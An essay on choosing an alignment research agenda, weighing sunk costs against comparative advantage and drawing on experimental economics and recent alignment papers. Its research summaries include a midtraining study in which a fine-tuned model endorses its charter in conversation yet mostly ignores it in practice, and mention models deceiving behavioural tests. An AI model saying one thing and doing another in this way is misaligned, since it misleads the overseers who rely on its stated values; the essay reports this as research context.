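# Sunk costs and comparative advantage in choosing an alignment research agenda

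## What choice does an alignment researcher with machine-learning skills face?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who had previously led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. Such an AI might still fail, as a well-meaning employee might. Some alignment researchers train models and test how they behave. Others want to explain how an AI system represents the world and comes to have goals. Someone skilled at one kind of work may wonder whether to take up the other.

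An alignment researcher might have spent six years fine-tuning language models (training existing models further on a smaller set of chosen examples) and writing evaluations to check how the resulting models behave. She is fast and reliable, and her employer has a team and software for this work. But she now suspects that the most important questions are about what happens inside the models. She has to decide whether to switch to studying those questions, and how much weight to give her six years of work when deciding.

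### Prosaic alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Christiano introduced the word "prosaic" in 2016 to describe one kind of AGI. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI as one "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Developers would build it by scaling up the learning methods they already have. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such AI without waiting for new ideas about intelligence.

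One of the two groups Christiano was arguing with held that nobody could do useful alignment work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. He answered that if AGI comes from known methods, researchers already know roughly what it will look like, and that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on the missing details. He also estimated how much those details could slow research. If the right approach is completely different for each version of some unknown detail, and the most likely version has a probability of one in four, a researcher who bets on that version loses at most a factor of four in speed.

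The other group, centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that no argument that this one was unsolvable was nearly rigorous enough. He added that if the pessimists were right, strong evidence would be worth having, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers.

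None of this mentions fine-tuning, but Christiano and others went on to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Ngo complains that this engineering soon lost its connection to the theory that was supposed to justify it. That is probably how "prosaic alignment" came to suggest a style of work based on training runs and test scores as much as a hypothesis about AGI.

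*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of the style. Midtraining is an extra stage, before fine-tuning, in which a model learns from documents that describe the principles its developers want it to follow. Developers hope the principles will then guide the model in situations that fine-tuning did not cover. Baines and colleagues invented a setting in which a model chooses which trading ships to send out, either by the rules of a charter or for maximum profit. They gave a model 190 million tokens (word fragments) of midtraining on the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship that complied with the charter was also the most profitable. When they tested it on cases where these were different ships, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples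 (2 percent) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 percent.

Our researcher could have done every step of this work, from writing the synthetic documents and running the training stages to varying the mixture of examples and scoring the results. In a more hopeful report from May 2026 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, training a model on the content of its specification improved how it generalised from later alignment training. She could help narrow the disagreement between the two results by running more experiments of the same sort.

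It might unsettle her, though, that when Baines and colleagues chatted with the two charter-trained models, both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, even though one now mostly ignored it when choosing ships. A defender of prosaic work can fairly point out that a behavioural test caught the difference, so the remedy is more and better tests. Someone drawn to studying AI cognition will ask what happens when nobody thinks of the right test.

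### The study of AI cognition

The study of AI cognition aims to explain how AI systems represent things, reason and form goals. The field is broad, and how much our researcher would have to learn depends heavily on which part of it she wants to work on.

Mechanistic interpretability is the agenda closest to her skills. It explains a model's behaviour from its internal weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the model computes from a particular input). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they doubt that tests of behaviour alone will catch a model that deceives its testers. They also find that interpretability researchers have different goals. Some want any internal signal that helps with a particular safety task, some hope for a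 complete account of the mechanism, and others study how structures form during training or try to get models to explain themselves. They leave open whether present methods are good enough for the failures that worry people most.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They asked it to write programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something, and searched for components that encoded the next step before the model began to write it. They found 122 attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Using these heads' outputs from three tokens before the relevant code began, they could produce a correct description of the coming step about 90 percent of the time. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the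 model wrote the same operation in C++ about 87 percent of the time, using quite different code.

This evidence is causal, because the researchers changed the inside of the model and its behaviour changed as a result. The 122 heads were enough for the task, since the model could still do it when almost all the other heads in its upper layers could no longer access the instructions. But the model also coped when those 122 lost access, and its performance collapsed only when the researchers cut off a wider set of 250. The prompt had also stated the goals, and finding a stated goal such as "check for palindromes" is quite different from finding one that a model conceals.

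Much of the daily work would be familiar to our researcher: loading a model, running it on many inputs, recording numbers and comparing conditions. They would need to learn what they can conclude from an intervention, and the 122 heads are a fair example of how easy it is to conclude too much.

Moving to learning theory applied to training is a longer step. One branch, singular learning theory, studies how many different settings of a model's parameters give nearly the same performance. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Some parameter settings near the trained ones have a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of the set of these settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If the data determine all *d* parameters, λ equals *d*/2, and each direction in which the parameters can move without changing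 the loss makes λ smaller. For example, with two parameters *u* and *v* and a loss of (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be if the data determined both parameters.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, asked whether this geometry is related to the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find. They used interventions to identify the components that a billion-parameter model uses to match brackets, and tracked all 144 of the model's components across 154 training checkpoints. When the loss became more sensitive to a component's parameters, the effect of removing that component tended to change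 too (a median rank correlation of 0.51). But much of that agreement was a trend common to the whole model, so this sensitivity is a weaker guide to what any single component is doing. *Patterning* (2026) applies the theory to choosing training data that shapes a model's internal structure. In a small bracket-balancing task, the method selects which of two algorithms the model learns. Our researcher's experience with training runs would help with this work, but she would need geometry and statistics that fine-tuning rarely requires.

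Agent foundations is the furthest from machine learning. It is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and abstractions are, and much of it involves no trained model. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example in which two programs that can read each other's source code play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, within ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. Arithmetic proves that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will cooperate, because each will find the proof it needs. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves that a sentence is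 true if provable, it also proves the sentence itself, so there is a proof that both cooperate.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if a single agent does well on average across a suitable family of multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of how the environment behaves from the agent's choices. The bound on the model's error tightens as the goals get longer. The result gives no guarantee for one-step goals, since an agent can do well at those without an accurate model of anything.

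Levine promises open problems that a mathematician with no experience of AI safety can take up. An alignment researcher with machine-learning skills, by contrast, knows the models well but may not have written a proof since university. For her, "switching to the study of AI cognition" could mean running new experiments on the same models or doing something close to a second doctorate.

### Where the border runs

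Researchers don't agree on where prosaic alignment ends. The essay *my research agenda and work* divides most alignment research into empirical study of current systems, which it equates with prosaic alignment, and theory about idealised agents. Interpretability of today's models is prosaic under that division, and also in Christiano's original sense, since the models are prosaic AI. Others treat interpretability as separate because its researchers try to explain models, while most prosaic researchers try to improve models' behaviour, and because its culture is different. Ngo blames some of the confusion on the phrase "prosaic alignment". Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers can just as easily take it to mean a prosaic way of doing alignment.

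People also disagree about which of this work counts as alignment. A commenter on the post *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* objected that the post counted a speculative, theoretical form of interpretability as alignment work but left out everyone who builds on current interpretability methods.

Some projects would fall on both sides of the line, wherever it was drawn. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports fine-tuning each of its base models on 66 datasets, one per value, with 5,000 prompts generated for each. The fine-tuning is prosaic research, but its purpose is to use representations of values to predict how the training will generalise.

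Sorting research by what it is meant to explain seems most useful for someone choosing what to work on. Mechanistic interpretability then belongs to the study of AI cognition, even though it examines prosaic models, and fine-tuning judged only by behaviour belongs to prosaic alignment.

The border would matter less if the two kinds of research could inform each other, and Ngo argues that they can. He thinks both Christiano and MIRI valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a means of building an aligned AGI from scratch. In his view, they overlooked the possibility that developers could build neural networks without understanding intelligence, and researchers could then use an understanding of intelligence to align them. Ngo attributes this oversight to picturing AGI as something people first build and then align, whereas in practice developers apply alignment techniques throughout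 the process. He is enthusiastic about agent foundations for this reason.

The argument shows that the two lines of research are compatible, but not that agent foundations will produce tools that work on a large neural network. The bracket-balancing result in *Patterning* is only weak evidence that it will. Even if the two lines support each other, our researcher still has to choose which to spend her next three years on.

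### Two arguments about the same six years

An alignment researcher with machine-learning skills might reason that she should use the skills she has. She can set up and trust a fine-tuning experiment much faster than a newcomer could, and if she leaves, that work slows down or stops. Economists would ask about her comparative advantage, which depends on what she gives up by choosing one job over another, compared with what other people would give up.

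The six years she has spent are a sunk cost, because they are gone whether she stays or leaves. Her decision should depend only on what she can achieve from now on, so the thought that leaving would "waste" those years is no reason to stay.

An alignment researcher can have both a comparative advantage in machine learning and sunk costs in it. The advantage comes from the skill she has now, and the sunk costs are the years she spent acquiring it. Only the skill can help her do useful work next year. The two are hard to separate because she would probably describe both by saying "I've put six years into this." She might mean that she is now unusually good at it, or that she couldn't bear for those years to have been for nothing.

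The first argument doesn't always favour staying, either. *My research agenda and work* describes a move from about 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience to predicting what AI with more human-like cognitive abilities would be like. The author draws on the neuroscience background to make those predictions, so using existing skills led to a new field. Our researcher's skill at running experiments might likewise be worth more in interpretability than where she is now, or the move might slow her down so much that she would do better to stay. The answer depends on how much of her skill carries over and how valuable each kind of research is, not on the six years she has already spent.

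## Which past investments are sunk costs, and which are still assets?

Suppose our researcher could measure the good she will do over the next three years, and it came to 10 units if she stayed with fine-tuning and evaluations and 8 if she moved to interpretability. Suppose also that her six years so far are a sunk cost of 12 units, counting everything else she could have done with the time. Subtracting 12 from each option gives −2 for staying and −4 for switching, so staying is better by 2. The difference would be the same if the sunk cost were 50 units or zero.

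If staying will yield *S*, switching will yield *W*, and the past cost is *K*, then the difference between the two options is (*S* − *K*) − (*W* − *K*) = *S* − *W*. The past cost drops out because it is the same for both options. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, points out that economists held this view for many years before they had the phrase "sunk costs", because it follows from the theory of opportunity cost. In that theory, the cost of a choice is whatever one gives up by making it, so a year already spent is not part of the cost of staying or switching.

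Her skill still affects the comparison, because it is part of the reason *S* is 10. If she had spent the six years on something unrelated, she might produce only 4 units by starting on fine-tuning now and 5 by starting on interpretability, in which case she should choose interpretability.

Suppose her general skill, such as knowing how to tell a real effect from a bug, adds 3 units to either option. That raises staying from 4 to 7 and switching to interpretability from 5 to 8, so interpretability is still ahead. The skill specific to her agenda adds another 3 to staying and nothing to switching, which puts staying ahead, 10 to 8. General skill gives her no reason to stay if it is worth the same in both places, so in this example only the specific skill favors staying.

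### Sorting the six years

The economist Gary Becker made a similar distinction in the 1960s in his work on human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a person productive. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, while specific training makes her more productive mainly at the firm that provides it. Becker reasoned that in a competitive labour market workers pay for general training themselves, often by accepting lower wages while they learn, because a firm that paid for it could lose the worker to a rival that offered her more. Firms are more willing to pay for specific training because rivals have no reason to offer her more for it.

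Becker separated skills that are useful at many firms from skills that are useful at only one. We have to separate them by research agenda instead, because a researcher can change either her employer or her agenda without changing the other. His reasoning still suggests that, roughly, a skill transfers if a team working on the other agenda would pay extra for someone who has it. An interpretability team would probably pay extra for someone who can keep a large training run from failing, but much less for someone who knows the quirks of one evaluation suite.

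| Part of her past | If she stays | If she switches | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years of work, and the salary paid for them | Gone | Gone | Leave it out |
| General skill: coding, experimental design, debugging | Useful | Useful | Count it under both options |
| Agenda-specific skill and tools: her evaluation suite, her feel for one kind of fine-tuning | Useful | Mostly useless | Count it under staying only |
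| Reputation and contacts | Useful | Partly useful | Count the part that moves with her |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. A reputation as a careful experimenter will probably help her anywhere, but being known as the person to ask about reward models won't help her much in agent foundations, where the people who decide on jobs and grants may never have heard of her. A colleague who will read her drafts is valuable in either field, though less so if he can't follow the new work.

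How she should sort her past investments also depends on which agenda she moves to. Experience with GPU clusters transfers if she moves to interpretability but is nearly worthless if she moves to proving theorems about idealised agents. She should value a specific asset by what it will produce from now on, which may be far less than the effort she put into it. A tool that took her a year to build is worth nothing if a free one now does the same job.

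An unfinished project can also count in favor of staying. If a researcher's paper needs one more month and would be useful to other people, she has a good reason to spend that month. The eleven months she has already spent matter only because they shortened the remaining work.

### Do people really honour sunk costs?

People honour a sunk cost when they let it influence a choice even though no option can recover it. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known evidence that they do this. After people said they wanted to buy season tickets to a theatre at Ohio University, the ticket seller charged them the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, at random. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The final sample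 was small (54 people), and the difference over the first five plays was significant only on a one-tailed test.

Another of their experiments is closer to research. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish their plane. When other students imagined having $1 million to spend but no project under way, only 10 of 60 said they would start one. The sunk cost may not explain the whole difference, because the first group also had a nearly finished plane, and people may simply like to finish things.

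Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students role-play investment decisions, and varied whether they were responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had gone well. Students who felt responsible for a failure put more money into the failing option than students whose earlier choice had succeeded. This form of the effect ought to worry a researcher who chose her own agenda and has defended it in public, but it has not replicated especially well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, one that failed and one with mixed results.

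Across 100 effect sizes from studies up to 2013, the average sunk-cost effect is about half a standard deviation, which is moderate. The effect fades with time when people are deciding whether to use something they have already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. When they are deciding whether to put more into an unfinished project, the effect is larger after a long delay. These studies concern money, and most of what a researcher has sunk is time, so the finding about delay may not apply to someone six years into an agenda.

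In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 821 American adults to repeat experiments from 2001 that had suggested people pay little attention to sunk time. In one scenario, participants chose between designing a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump for a competition. Both would take equally long to finish, but last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. Of those told they had already spent time on the engine but not the pump, 34.5 percent chose the engine, against 7.1 percent of those told of no earlier work. The original study had found almost no difference. But in a second scenario, participants chose between a theatre show and a concert they would enjoy more. Only 13.3 percent chose the theatre when they had spent more time getting its ticket, against 48.2 percent when they had spent more money on it.

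The rocket engine experiment is probably the closest of these to our researcher's choice, and about two-thirds of the people with sunk time disregarded that time. Some of the rest may have believed that their work had given them an asset, knowledge of engines, even though the remaining work was equal in the scenario.

The sunk cost effect is often smaller when researchers observe what people do instead of asking what they would do. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task and set the price at random after they had bought it. Participants knew the possible prices beforehand, so a high price could not suggest that the task was a good one, as the paper argues it could in the theatre experiment. Paying $2 more led people to keep counting for 1.1 minutes longer (0.09 standard deviations), in a task that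 lasted about 14 minutes on average. On YouTube, the same researchers varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement and found no overall effect on how long they spent with the video. They also list earlier field experiments, on water purification, mosquito nets and tutorials, in which people who had paid more for something did not use it more.

The sunk-cost effect can even reverse. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave people a two-stage investment. According to a summary by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a higher initial cost made people less committed. But Nautilus' *The Mental Glitch That Makes Us Throw Good Money After Bad* notes that a large consortium did replicate the usual effect. The effect seems to be real, but it varies so much with the setting that nobody could predict its size in a new one.

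Nobody appears to have tested scientists who were choosing between research agendas. The closest study, *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration* (Garland, Sandefur and Rogers, 1990), gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which a company had drilled between one and four dry wells. According to Heath (1995), the geologists became less willing to invest as the costs mounted. They may simply have been using good judgment, since a dry well is also evidence about the ground. Failed experiments give researchers evidence too, but they are much easier to explain away than dry wells.

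Heath also argues that people make the opposite mistake and abandon things that are still worth the further investment they need. So it would be unfair to conclude that a colleague is committing the sunk-cost fallacy just because she has stayed in prosaic alignment for six years. She may be staying because of what she has already invested or because she is good at the work, and the experiments give an outside observer no way to tell which.

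### Are there good reasons to attend to past costs?

Some economists and philosophers think it is often sensible to consider past costs. Some of their arguments hold up better than others when the aim is to reduce a risk to other people.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs can be rational because of the information they carry, because of reputation, and because money and time are limited. The point about information seems right. After six years, our researcher knows a lot about how quickly her agenda progresses, but this doesn't always favour staying. If she has three useful results, she should be more optimistic about the next year if they took her two years than if they took her six. For a given record of results, more time spent is a reason to expect less from continuing, whereas people usually treat sunk costs as a reason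 to continue.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) traces the sunk-cost bias to limited memory. Someone who can't recall exactly why she began a project can take the size of her investment as a sign that she once had good reasons. That makes sense if she has no other evidence, but a researcher can reread her old proposals. In alignment, she should also ask whether her reasons still apply, because the models have changed so much since she wrote those proposals.

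Limits on money and time also still matter. A researcher who has used up her savings may not be able to afford a year of unpaid study. But her constraint is how much money she has now, and she would be in the same position if she had never had any savings.

Reputation is a mixed case. Collaborators may hesitate to begin a two-year project with someone who dropped her last three, and if their hesitation would make her future work less useful, she should take it into account. Doody (2019) goes further, holding that it can be reasonable to want a plausible story about oneself that doesn't reveal "diachronic misfortune", roughly a run of choices that went badly when taken together. Hiding such misfortune can protect one's reputation as a good teammate, and continuing a project is sometimes the way to hide it.

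The wish to keep a tidy record is a poor guide for people working on a shared risk. If an agenda has stalled, other researchers and funders need to know, and someone who carries on to protect her record is withholding that from them. She may not need to hide it anyway, because a change of agenda can be part of a coherent career story, such as "I spent six years finding out how models behave, and then I wanted to know why."

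In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly defends honouring sunk costs by arguing that present choices can't change past events but can give them a point they would otherwise lack. In the example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), other people have made large sacrifices for something valuable, and one would prefer that they had not made them in vain. A researcher might feel this way about a mentor who spent years building the agenda she now works on. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018) found that people honour sunk costs that somebody else incurred.

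In *Sunk Costs*, a response on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Brian (2004) grants that the paper makes interesting points but is not convinced. His example of the fallacy is a baseball team that kept using a player on a $5 million salary long after he had shown he wasn't worth it.

Kelly may be right that a preference of this kind is not irrational, but acting on it can harm other people. Arkes and Blumer note that during the Vietnam War some people opposed ending the fighting before total victory because that would waste the lives already lost. Following their advice would have led to more deaths. Most people seem to give some weight to this kind of harm. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found that people honoured sunk costs less when continuing would hurt somebody else. If our researcher's choice affects how likely an AI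 system is to harm people, those people gain nothing from her past making a satisfying story.

The researcher could also accept Kelly's argument and still leave. She presumably spent the six years on fine-tuning because she wanted AI to be safe. If so, AI turning out safe would redeem those years, and the best way to redeem them is to do whatever now helps most with safety, even if that means leaving. Kelly's reasoning favours staying only if the researcher cared about the agenda for its own sake.

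*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) defends a related view. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not sunk while a person can still change what it contributes to their excellence as an agent with long-term goals. This argument concerns what is good for the person choosing. She is entitled to give her own life some weight, and might reasonably let it break a tie, but it would be odd to count that weight as a reduction in risk.

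The last defence treats honouring sunk costs as a tool. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, describes someone who knows she tends to honour them. On Friday she buys a ticket for Saturday's concert so that she won't stay at home. Showing the ticket to a doubtful friend can also convince him that she will go. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used considerations like these against the economists' doctrine, and Steele replies that they do not refute it. Even if Steele is right, the tool could still help a researcher persist. Research is discouraging, and someone who reconsiders her agenda after every bad week will finish nothing. But a review date fixed in advance would protect her equally well, and it would not push her to continue if the results are poor when the date arrives.

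The arguments that still hold are about what she has learned, what she has left and whom she can still work with. These already affect *S* and *W*, so she would count them twice if she also added her past investment.

### The fresh-start test

Knowing about sunk costs may not help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another they expected to enjoy more, then found that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, 20 chose the $100 trip. Students who had never taken economics chose it at about the same rate. Petrov and colleagues likewise found no benefit from having people read a short passage on opportunity cost. But Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) found in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* that even brief training changed how people reasoned and what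 they reported doing.

A simple question may be more useful than a theory. *Do you think like an economist?* (Nisbett, 2015) suggests that someone with a ticket to a basketball game imagine she hadn't paid for it and ask whether she would buy one now. If not, she should stay home.

For a researcher, the question should be whether someone given her skills, tools and contacts today, with no history in either agenda, would choose the one she is in. In the example at the start of this section, that person would compare 10 with 8 and stay. If the researcher ignored her six years altogether, she would also ignore the skill she gained in them, so she would compare 4 with 5 and leave when she ought to stay.

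The newcomer should get her records too. Without them, the newcomer wouldn't know that nobody learned anything new from the last two evaluation projects, which is some of the best evidence she has.

The test depends on estimates, which a sunk cost may already have distorted. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success, those who had already put money into it in the scenario said 41 percent on average, and those who hadn't said 34. It might help to ask a friend to make the estimates, or to pretend that the decision is a friend's. When the company in the scenario belonged to somebody else, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) would have finished the plane, compared with 41 of 48 (85 percent) when it was their own. Most students still chose to finish a bad plane, though, and a similar change to the ski-trip question made no significant difference.

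The test also leaves out what our researcher would lose by leaving her current work. It already counts the time spent learning interpretability, because the imaginary newcomer would have to learn it too. But the newcomer has no job to resign from, no half-finished projects and no junior colleague who was promised a year of supervision. Suppose our researcher becomes more hopeful about interpretability and raises her estimate for switching from 8 to 11. The newcomer would now choose interpretability, by 11 to 10. But if our researcher would lose 2 units by leaving, switching gives her only 9, so she should stay.

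## What does comparative advantage say, now that AI writes much of the code?

So far our researcher has compared only her own two options, but other people can do alignment research too. The theory of comparative advantage describes how people with different abilities should divide work between them. David Ricardo explained it in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) with an example about trade in wine and cloth. Portugal needs 80 men working for a year to make one unit of wine and 90 to make one unit of cloth, while England needs 120 for the wine and 100 for the cloth. Portugal needs less labour for both, but it still gains by making only wine and buying its cloth from England, because making a unit of wine means giving up only 0.89 units of cloth in Portugal, compared with 1.2 in England.

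In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a third at shoes and by a fifth at hats. Ricardo concluded that the better man should make only shoes and the other only hats. The weaker man has a comparative advantage in hats because he gives up fewer shoes for each hat than the better man does.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two alignment researchers, Ana and Ben, can each spend the next year on either prosaic or cognition-focused research. Ana would produce 10 units of prosaic work or 4 of cognition-focused work, and Ben would produce 6 or 3. A unit might be roughly one good paper, and the two kinds of unit need not be equally valuable.

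Ana is better at both kinds of work. But she gives up 2.5 units of prosaic work (10 divided by 4) for each unit of cognition-focused work, while Ben gives up only 2 (6 divided by 3). Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in studying AI cognition, and Ana has it in prosaic alignment.

To decide who should do what, they also need the value ratio, which is how many units of prosaic work one unit of cognition-focused work is worth. The table gives the total value of their year, in prosaic units, at three value ratios.

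| Value ratio | Both do prosaic work | Only Ben switches | Only Ana switches | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 | 14.5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 16.75 | 15 | 15.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 21 |

If the value ratio is below 2, both should do prosaic work. Between 2 and 2.5, only Ben should switch to interpretability, and above 2.5 both should. At a ratio of 2.25, a manager who moved only Ana to interpretability because she is better at it than Ben would get a total of 15, less than if neither had moved.

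So comparative advantage determines who should move first, and the value ratio determines how many should move. Two people could agree on all four numbers for Ana and Ben and still disagree about whether anyone should switch, if one thinks the value ratio is 1.5 and the other thinks it is 3. Much of the dispute between advocates of the two kinds of research is about that ratio, so comparative advantage can't settle it. Ana's comparative advantage in prosaic alignment isn't enough reason for her to stay, because she would still have it at a value ratio of 3, when she ought to leave.

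"Do what you are best at" is a common but mistaken reading of comparative advantage. If it means doing what you do better than other people, Ben has nothing to do, because Ana is better at both kinds of work. If it means doing the work where your own output is highest, Ben would choose prosaic work because 6 is more than 3, but the two numbers count different things, and a unit of prosaic work may be worth less than a unit of the other kind. The advice also ignores what work is needed. Someone could be the best in the world at maintaining an evaluation suite that hardly anyone uses, and still do more good as an average interpretability researcher.

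### What would Ana need to know about Ben?

If the value ratio is fixed, they can find the best division of work without knowing anything about each other. She compares the ratio with her own 2.5, and he compares it with his own 2.

Other people's choices matter when the value ratio falls as more people switch. That seems likely in a small field, where the first few arrivals take the most promising questions and supervisors are limited. Suppose the first 3 units of cognition-focused work each year are worth 3 prosaic units each, and any further units are worth 1.5. If Ana and Ben each decide without knowing about the other, Ana expects 10.5 from switching (9 for the first 3 units and 1.5 for the fourth) and 10 from staying, while Ben expects 9 from switching and 6 from staying, so both switch. Together they produce 7 units of cognition-focused work worth 15, less than the 16 they would have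 produced if both had stayed. If only Ben had switched, the total would have been 19.

To use comparative advantage properly, Ana has to know who else might do the work, what those people would do otherwise, and how fast the work loses value as more people join. A merchant needs to know only the prices. Ricardo's merchant buys cloth for £45 in England and sells it for £50 in Portugal, without needing to know how many men it took to make it. Alignment research has no price like this. Salaries and grants come closest, but they depend on what funders believe about the value ratio, and funders can disagree about it as researchers do.

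Hiring managers usually know the most about the other applicants. Our researcher could apply for an interpretability job and, if she gets an offer, ask whom the team would hire instead and what that person is doing now. If the next candidate is nearly as good and would leave alignment research if not hired, she adds little by accepting.

### Does this kind of calculation discourage discoveries?

When DeepMind's interpretability team cited comparative advantage among its reasons for changing direction in December 2025, Richard Ngo objected that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo also argues that the most productive places to think encourage unusual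 ideas.

The objection has some force in Ana's case, because her 4 units describe an ordinary year. Suppose switching also gave her a small chance of a discovery worth 500 prosaic units. If that chance is 2 percent, it adds 10 units on average, as much as a year of her prosaic work, and she should switch even at a value ratio of 1.5. If it is 0.2 percent, it adds only 1 unit, and she should stay at that ratio. She can't tell in advance which chance is closer to the truth, so her calculation would look exact but depend almost entirely on a guess.

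Guesses of this kind also tend to suit the person making them. In *What just happened?*, Ngo points out that there are so many possible futures that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her preferred work is important. For example, he remembers a colleague presenting WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, as alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo considers one of the events that have most accelerated AI. The value ratio is at least as easy to skew, since nobody has measured it, and a researcher with a good job in prosaic alignment has a motive to put it at 1.5.

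The best reply is to limit curiosity without giving it up. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's new approach, recommends that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach or project. This works well for experiments on models but much less well for agent foundations, where a newcomer might need more than two weeks just to learn the definitions, and there may be no known task that would test the result.

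Another researcher answered Ngo that the great majority of the world's progress comes from more incremental work. Newton is also a convenient example, because few people remember the scholars whose curiosity led nowhere. Curiosity can also be included in the calculation. If Ana finds AI cognition so absorbing that she would produce 5 units a year instead of 4, her opportunity cost falls from 2.5 to 2, the same as Ben's. But none of this helps her estimate the chance of a great discovery, and I think Ngo is right that the numbers are of little use for that.

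### Two ways in which agents could change the answer

AI agents can carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a training script, running it and fixing whatever goes wrong. They could affect Ana and Ben's choice in opposite ways.

Suppose the value ratio starts at 1.5, so Ana and Ben should both do prosaic work. Agents then make engineering abundant. Anyone can easily get a fine-tuning experiment run, the most useful experiments soon get done, and an extra unit of prosaic work becomes worth half as much as before. The value ratio doubles to 3, so both should switch, even though their skills haven't changed.

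But agents might instead make Ana more productive. Suppose they triple her prosaic output to 30 units a year, with each unit still worth the same, and do nothing for her cognition-focused work. She now gives up 7.5 prosaic units for each cognition-focused unit, so even a value ratio of 3 is far too low to justify switching.

If Ana's output of prosaic work triples and the worth of each unit falls to a third at the same time, the value ratio goes from 1.5 to 4.5 and her threshold goes from 2.5 to 7.5, so she is as far from switching as before. Agents bring her closer to switching to the study of AI cognition only if the worth of a unit of prosaic work falls faster than her output of it grows. With her output tripled and a starting ratio of 1.5, that worth would have to fall to less than a fifth of its original level before she should switch.

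Agents can also help with cognition-focused work, since much of interpretability consists of running code on models. If they tripled both kinds of output, Ana's threshold would go back to 2.5. Agents could even reverse the order in which people should move. Ricardo concluded that if England found a much better way to make wine, the two countries might "exchange employments", with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. Similarly, if agents doubled Ana's cognition-focused output to 8 and did nothing for Ben, she would give up 1.25 prosaic units for each cognition-focused unit, while he would give up 2, so she should move first.

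An Econlib article from May 2026 argues that people keep a comparative advantage over the agents themselves, because time is scarce for people and computing power is scarce for AI. An agent that reads a scan can't use the same computing power for something else, so it makes sense to leave some work to people even if AI is better at all of it.

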